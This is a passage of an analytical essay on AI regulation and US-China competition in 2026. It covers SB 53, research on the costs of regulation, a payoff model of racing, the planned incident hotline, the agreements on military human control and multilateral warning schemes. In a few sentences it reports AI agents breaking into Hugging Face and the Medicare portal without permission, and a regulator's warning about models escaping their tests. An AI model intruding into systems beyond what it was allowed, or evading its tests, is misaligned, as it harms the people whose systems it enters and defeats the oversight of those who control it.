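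Different deadlines are probably only a small burden for a company with half a billion dollars in revenue, which can write one report to the strictest standard and send it to everyone. Conflicting definitions are more expensive because lawyers have to review each incident several times. A single federal definition would remove that cost, and Congress could adopt one without barring states from requiring more.

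Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent checks on AI, objects that the technology moves faster than any law, so writing perfect rules and freezing them won't work. In a collection of endorsements published by Capitol Releases, Freedman calls instead for competing private verifiers who answer for real-world results. European, Californian and Korean law all rely on training thresholds that are already going out of date, which gives some support to the claim that law can't keep up. The case for private verifiers depends on holding them accountable, because verifiers who compete for customers have a reason to be lenient unless a mistake hurts them more than losing a client.

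### Have the rules slowed anyone down?

The laws on frontier models are too new for anyone to have measured their effects well. SB 53 is 11 months old, and the EU's enforcement powers are newer. American labs have released stronger models throughout 2026, but, as in China, the labs' success is weak evidence of how much the rules slow innovation.

There is some reason to expect California's SB 53 to be a light burden at first, because it mostly requires what leading developers were already doing. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, before the law took effect. The burden would grow if competition tempted a company to drop these practices, which is also when the law would start to matter.

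Research on older European rules gives more cause for concern. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), the economists Rebecca Janßen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019, a period in the middle of which the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, took effect. About a third of the available apps disappeared, and the number of new apps fell by half in the quarters that followed. Some of the apps that disappeared were no great loss because they had few users or handled data badly, but the fall in new apps suggests that the law also kept out products people would have wanted.

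The finding applies poorly to SB 53 because that law exempts small developers from most of its duties, whereas the GDPR also covered people who wrote apps alone. It applies better to the South Korean law. Shortly before that law took effect, the Startup Alliance, which supports new companies, surveyed 101 Korean AI startups and found that only about 2% had a plan for complying. Unprepared companies may still cope, especially while fines are suspended, but their position is closer to that of the Chinese startups buying filing documents on Taobao than to OpenAI's.

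Exempting small companies from rules can discourage innovation. In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (2023), Philippe Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud and John Van Reenen studied French companies, which face many additional labour rules once they have 50 employees. They found that companies just below that size were less likely to innovate in response to new demand, because growing would subject them to the rules. They estimated that the rules reduced innovation across the economy by about 5%. A threshold of $500 million in revenue should do much less damage, because few companies are near it and a fast-growing AI lab has too much to gain from growth to stay below it.

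Delayed products are the most visible effect on innovation in Europe, as in China. Apple's AI features reached iPhones in the EU at the end of March 2025, five months after the United States, while Chinese customers were still waiting in October 2026. Apple blamed the EU delay on the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that makes large platforms open up to rivals. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models hadn't started when the features arrived, so the delay is little evidence of how much safety rules slow innovation.

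The costs of the informal American approach may be the hardest to measure. If the NSA does hold back an unreleased model for a few months, the developer's customers lose its benefits for that time, but researchers have no filing date from which to count the delay.

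## Does rivalry between states weaken control?

A government that holds back its own companies' models has to consider what rival countries are doing. If two governments each fear that caution at home will give the other the lead, both will move faster than either would alone.

Suppose two equally strong countries are developing AI, and leading is worth 100 points. They split the points if they move at the same pace, but if only one goes fast, it gets all 100. A country that goes fast runs a 10% risk of losing control of a system. In such an accident, that country would lose 200 points and the other 100, so their average losses are 20 and 10 points.

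| | Country B is careful | Country B goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| Country A is careful | A 50, B 50 | A −10, B 80 |
| Country A goes fast | A 80, B −10 | A 20, B 20 |

A gets 30 more points by going fast than by being careful, whatever B does, and the same is true of B. So both go fast and get 20 points each, but they would have got 50 each if both had been careful. Without a rival, A would have no lead to win or lose and would avoid the risk.

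The result changes if the country that causes an accident bears more of the harm. If it lost 600 points instead of 200, its expected loss would be 60, more than the 50 points it can gain by going fast. Each country would then be careful for its own sake, even if the other went fast. Harm to the other country never affects the choice, as with the companies in Acemoglu and Lensman's model.

### When the argument holds

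Caution always slows work down, though some precautions slow it only slightly. Beijing's city government says it halved filing times by giving companies guidance, without dropping any safety requirement.

The case for haste also depends on the lead being worth a lot. In September 2026 President Trump told reporters that the United States was at least a year ahead of China, and perhaps two, and was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. If the lead is that long, American labs could test every model for three months before release and still be ahead, so Trump's estimate weakens that case.

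Other measures show a smaller gap. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) cites Stanford's AI Index, in which the best American model was only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one on the Arena benchmark in March. With a gap that narrow, the United States could lose its lead in three months. But the lead would be worth less, because China would soon match any new ability.

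Julian Gewirtz, who worked on China at the National Security Council under President Biden, argues in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that capability and vulnerability rise together, so neither the United States nor China can become so dominant that safety stops mattering.

China's behaviour in 2023 is evidence against the simple argument that rivalry weakens control. Its chatbots were well behind OpenAI's, yet according to CNA, Chinese companies delayed their launches for months while the CAC finished its rules. A government that cared only about the race would have rushed the chatbots out. The harm officials feared most, uncensored political content, would have hurt the Party first. The race still had some influence, since officials narrowed the strictest rule on training data before issuing the final version.

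A similar reason can explain the NSA's reported request that American companies pause their cryptography research, because broken encryption would expose American banks as well as Chinese ones. Rivalry probably weakens control most where the harm is uncertain, comes late or falls mainly on other countries.

Light rules can also have domestic causes. In the same ChinaTalk conversation, Matt Sheehan says Chinese officials first control what a new technology lets people say, then use it to upgrade the economy, and finally deal with its social effects. They followed this sequence with the internet from about 2012 and with AI from 2021. Some of the recent push to spread AI may therefore be a stage in this sequence rather than a response to Washington.

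### The calls for a slowdown

In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI called for slower development of the most advanced AI. Altman said that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", as ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) reports.

CNA quotes the replies in China's state press. China Daily called the proposal a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance and compared it to a club that drafts its membership rules before announcing the guest list. Global Times described it as a "Cold War playbook" for holding back Chinese AI and argued that excluding China would raise the risk of loss of control.

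Trump drew the opposite conclusion on the day China Daily's editorial appeared, claiming that restricting AI would benefit China and that the only guardrail AI needed was a "strong and smart president". The two conclusions concern different slowdowns. A slowdown that also bound Chinese labs would keep the United States ahead, while one that bound only American labs would let China catch up. No one can say whom a proposal favours until it specifies who must slow down and how each side could check the other.

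The Chinese suspicion has a reasonable basis. The invented example assumed two equal countries, but if one is ahead, a joint pause gives it most of the points. According to the Fudan commentary, Anthropic had also argued in May that chips were essential to frontier AI and that Chinese labs were using loopholes in American export controls. A Chinese lab could fairly ask why it should accept a pause proposed by a company that also wants to limit the lab's access to chips.

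The editorials mostly attacked the motive behind the proposal, but a self-interested proposal can still be right about the danger. Two weeks earlier, the CAC itself had warned about models escaping their tests. A spokesperson for China's foreign ministry came closer to an answer, saying that no single country or company could solve the problem and that the United Nations should take the main role. This doesn't settle whether Chinese labs should slow down in the meantime.

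American officials use China to argue against regulation more generally. The administration criticised AI companies for "doomerism" and proposals for global governance, and cited the need to outpace China as a reason for only the lightest rules, according to *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (Al-Sayed, 2026), a commentary for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group.

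Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has made the strongest case for this position. In November he argued that the best defence against attacks with Chinese models was for American labs to stay at the frontier, according to *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'* (Frudd, 2026). His argument has some force, because hackers already use Chinese open-weight models and would still have them if American labs slowed down.

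Bessent went further and wrongly blamed Chinese models for every AI-based attack. OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face and the Medicare portal. Staying ahead may protect Americans from other people's models, but it doesn't protect them from models that American companies lose control of.

### A hotline without a threshold

Rivals who won't slow down together might still warn each other. American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Biden and Xi agreed that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The talks lapsed in 2025. The Trump administration had dismissed AI safety, and Gewirtz thinks it took the subject more seriously only after seeing what Anthropic's Mythos model could do. Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to restart the dialogue.

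At their Washington summit in late September, the United States and China added "a bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. The two governments' texts, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical except for the name of the technology. The White House calls it "super intelligence" and said the leaders had agreed on the term, but the Chinese text still uses the term AI.

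EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements don't specify what counts as an incident, who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert. Specialists disagree about the threshold. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo expects an alert when an agent gets into websites or other systems without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, thinks the two sides would focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

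If the OpenAI agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal in June had broken into a Chinese health portal instead, Chinese security staff might have noticed commands arriving from American servers and suspected an attack. OpenAI took 84 days to report the real breach, so Washington might have had nothing to tell Beijing during that time. Once American officials knew, they would have sent an alert under Triolo's threshold but perhaps not under Chan's, because the agent did no serious damage.

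Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, warns that in such a case it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

The channel therefore depends on domestic law. Triolo told VOA that both governments would first have to make their big AI companies report serious incidents. The United States has no such federal requirement. China's applies to the operator of the damaged network, so a Chinese lab whose agent broke into an American hospital would probably not have to report it to the CAC.

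Al-Sayed makes the same objection to the channel's usual model, the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers that Washington and Moscow set up in 1987. Those centres pass on notices about missiles and other things that governments control, but private companies hold most of what the AI channel would need.

The Cold War precedents are still somewhat encouraging. The first hotline opened in 1963, the year after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and the United States used it during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973 to prevent miscalculation. In 2013 the United States and Russia extended the nuclear centres' role to cyber crises. In 2016 President Obama used the hotline to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the American election.

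War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) describes arrangements like these as confidence-building measures, meaning voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other without limiting their weapons. Governments can easily abandon them. In 2023, for example, Russia stopped sharing information about its armed forces under a European agreement of this kind. But when a government that regularly shares information suddenly stops, the change can itself act as an early warning.

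### What a warning gives away

A useful warning tells the recipient what a system did, how it did it and which weakness it exploited, and each of these details can help a rival.

A warning about an accident like the one in the hypothetical Chinese portal would reveal little. The victim's own records may already show the intrusion, so Washington would mainly be telling the victim that it was unintended and that the company had stopped the agent. Under the cost-loss rule, such a warning would be worth sending even if the chance of a violent misunderstanding were small. It would help only if the recipient believed it, and a government could also describe a deliberate attack as an accident.

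A state gives up much more by sharing a warning about an ability that a lab has just discovered. The weaknesses in encryption that Anthropic and OpenAI announced on 5 December are an extreme case. Any alert precise enough for Beijing to repair its own systems would also have shown it where to attack American ones. The NSA also spies abroad, so it might prefer that a foreign government keep using weak encryption, though it did brief Britain, an ally.

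Even sharing safety tests is awkward because, as Sheehan points out, learning how to test a model for a dangerous ability may help a developer build that ability. He still favours sharing fairly general information about testing, because Chinese labs, busy with their government's compliance requirements, test much less for frontier risks than American labs do. That gap could also harm the United States, for example if criminals used a poorly tested Chinese model to attack an American water company.

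Bessent has suggested avoiding this problem by concentrating on threats from third parties. According to the Fudan commentary, he said in May that the two countries would work on a protocol to keep "non-state actors" from obtaining powerful models. Both governments can support that without discussing their own weapons. But such a protocol is hard to reconcile with China's promotion of open-weight models, which criminals can download as easily as anyone else. The export controls that Beijing drafted in October would completely ban exports of only the most dangerous Chinese models.

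### What Shenzhen put in writing

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision made with AI. That wasn't in any written statement released after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

The Chinese account promised more cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites a Xinhua report that Xi had urged Trump to work with China to "ensure that AI remains under human control". At a press conference, Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and also said that "whoever wins SI wins".

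The 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons was narrower but firmer. The White House published it, and China's official summary contained the same point, as the Honolulu Star-Advertiser reported.

Bessent also described the Shenzhen agreement in two ways that differ greatly in practice. He said humans should be involved in "any" military decision, but also that no "major" operation should start without a human. A drone that chose its own target in a small skirmish would break the first rule but might not break the second. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

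The race argument applies most directly to military decisions. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that China's military wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before its adversaries. Human checks take time, so each side has a reason to shorten its own if it expects the other to do the same. Liao fears that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure will come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

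A rule about human involvement also does not address one of the likelier accidents, in which people who are fully in charge of a decision act on a false report. According to War on the Rocks, a false intelligence report generated by AI nearly started a war between the United States and China in spring 2026, during the American operation against Iran.

A spoken agreement depends on the people who made it. Trump told Xi that there would be no problem "as long as you and I are in charge", but he has two years left in office, and his party had just lost both chambers of Congress, as CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its controls to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres in other countries.

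### Warnings beyond Washington and Beijing

Other proposals bring in more countries, though none yet has both the two rivals and a duty to warn.

| | Who has joined | What they would share | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China incident channel, September 2026 | The two governments | Alerts about AI incidents | A definition of "incident", staff, and reports from companies |
| World AI Cooperation Organization, July 2026 | China and 29 other countries, including Russia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan | Training and technology | The United States, and any reported duty to share incidents |
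| World Internet Conference proposal, November 2025 | About 40 experts | Test tools, testing platforms and early warnings | Governments |
| Paris Call, 9 November 2026 | Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies | Alerts about serious incidents | Deadlines, common risk limits, the United States and China |
| UN Secretary-General's request, 23 November 2026 | Nobody yet | Still to be negotiated | A text, and American support |

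Xi promoted the World AI Cooperation Organization at the Asia-Pacific summit in November 2025, while the United States was rejecting AI regulation through international bodies, according to Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*. The organization's founding members signed the agreement just before Xi's July 2026 speech in Shanghai, where it will be based. Ng and Chan (2026), in *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world*, quote a consultant who sees it as China's answer to Pax Silica, an American-led group on AI supply chains whose members include Japan, Britain and India.

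That week Xi offered developing countries practical help, including 5,000 training places over five years and access for 30 countries to a Chinese weather model that provides early warnings. Those warnings are about storms, not dangerous AI systems. The organisation could later start warning members about dangerous AI systems too, but many governments see it as belonging to one side, so it may struggle to get incident reports from the other.

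The World Internet Conference experts, led by Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, made the most far-reaching proposals on warnings. Their plan puts the UN at the centre. Countries would use common tests, agree on limits for AI in sensitive fields such as biological weapons and missiles, and activate emergency protocols when they identified a catastrophic risk. Those protocols could include suspending an experiment or stopping a model's deployment.

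This partly solves the problem of secrecy, because a shared test can produce a warning without a government revealing its methods. But each country would have to let its models be tested and trust whoever ran the platform. The experts also lacked political support. The CAC organises the conference, but AI Safety in China found that the official accounts of the main sessions barely mentioned AI and left out AI safety.

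Companies signed the Paris Call themselves, an advantage the US–China channel lacks. The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not Google or Meta. The Call's commitments are loose. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that it requires outside testing only "where appropriate" and sets no deadline for alerts, so even OpenAI's slow report to Australia could have met the commitment on alerts.

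UN Secretary-General António Guterres has asked for something closer to the experts' plan. On 23 November he called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). China says it wants the UN to lead, but American support is unlikely because Trump opposes regulation, a position he had repeated in Shenzhen a few days earlier.

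Other countries could still write the framework without the United States, but they would lack legal authority over most of the labs with the strongest models, unless those labs signed up voluntarily, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in Paris.
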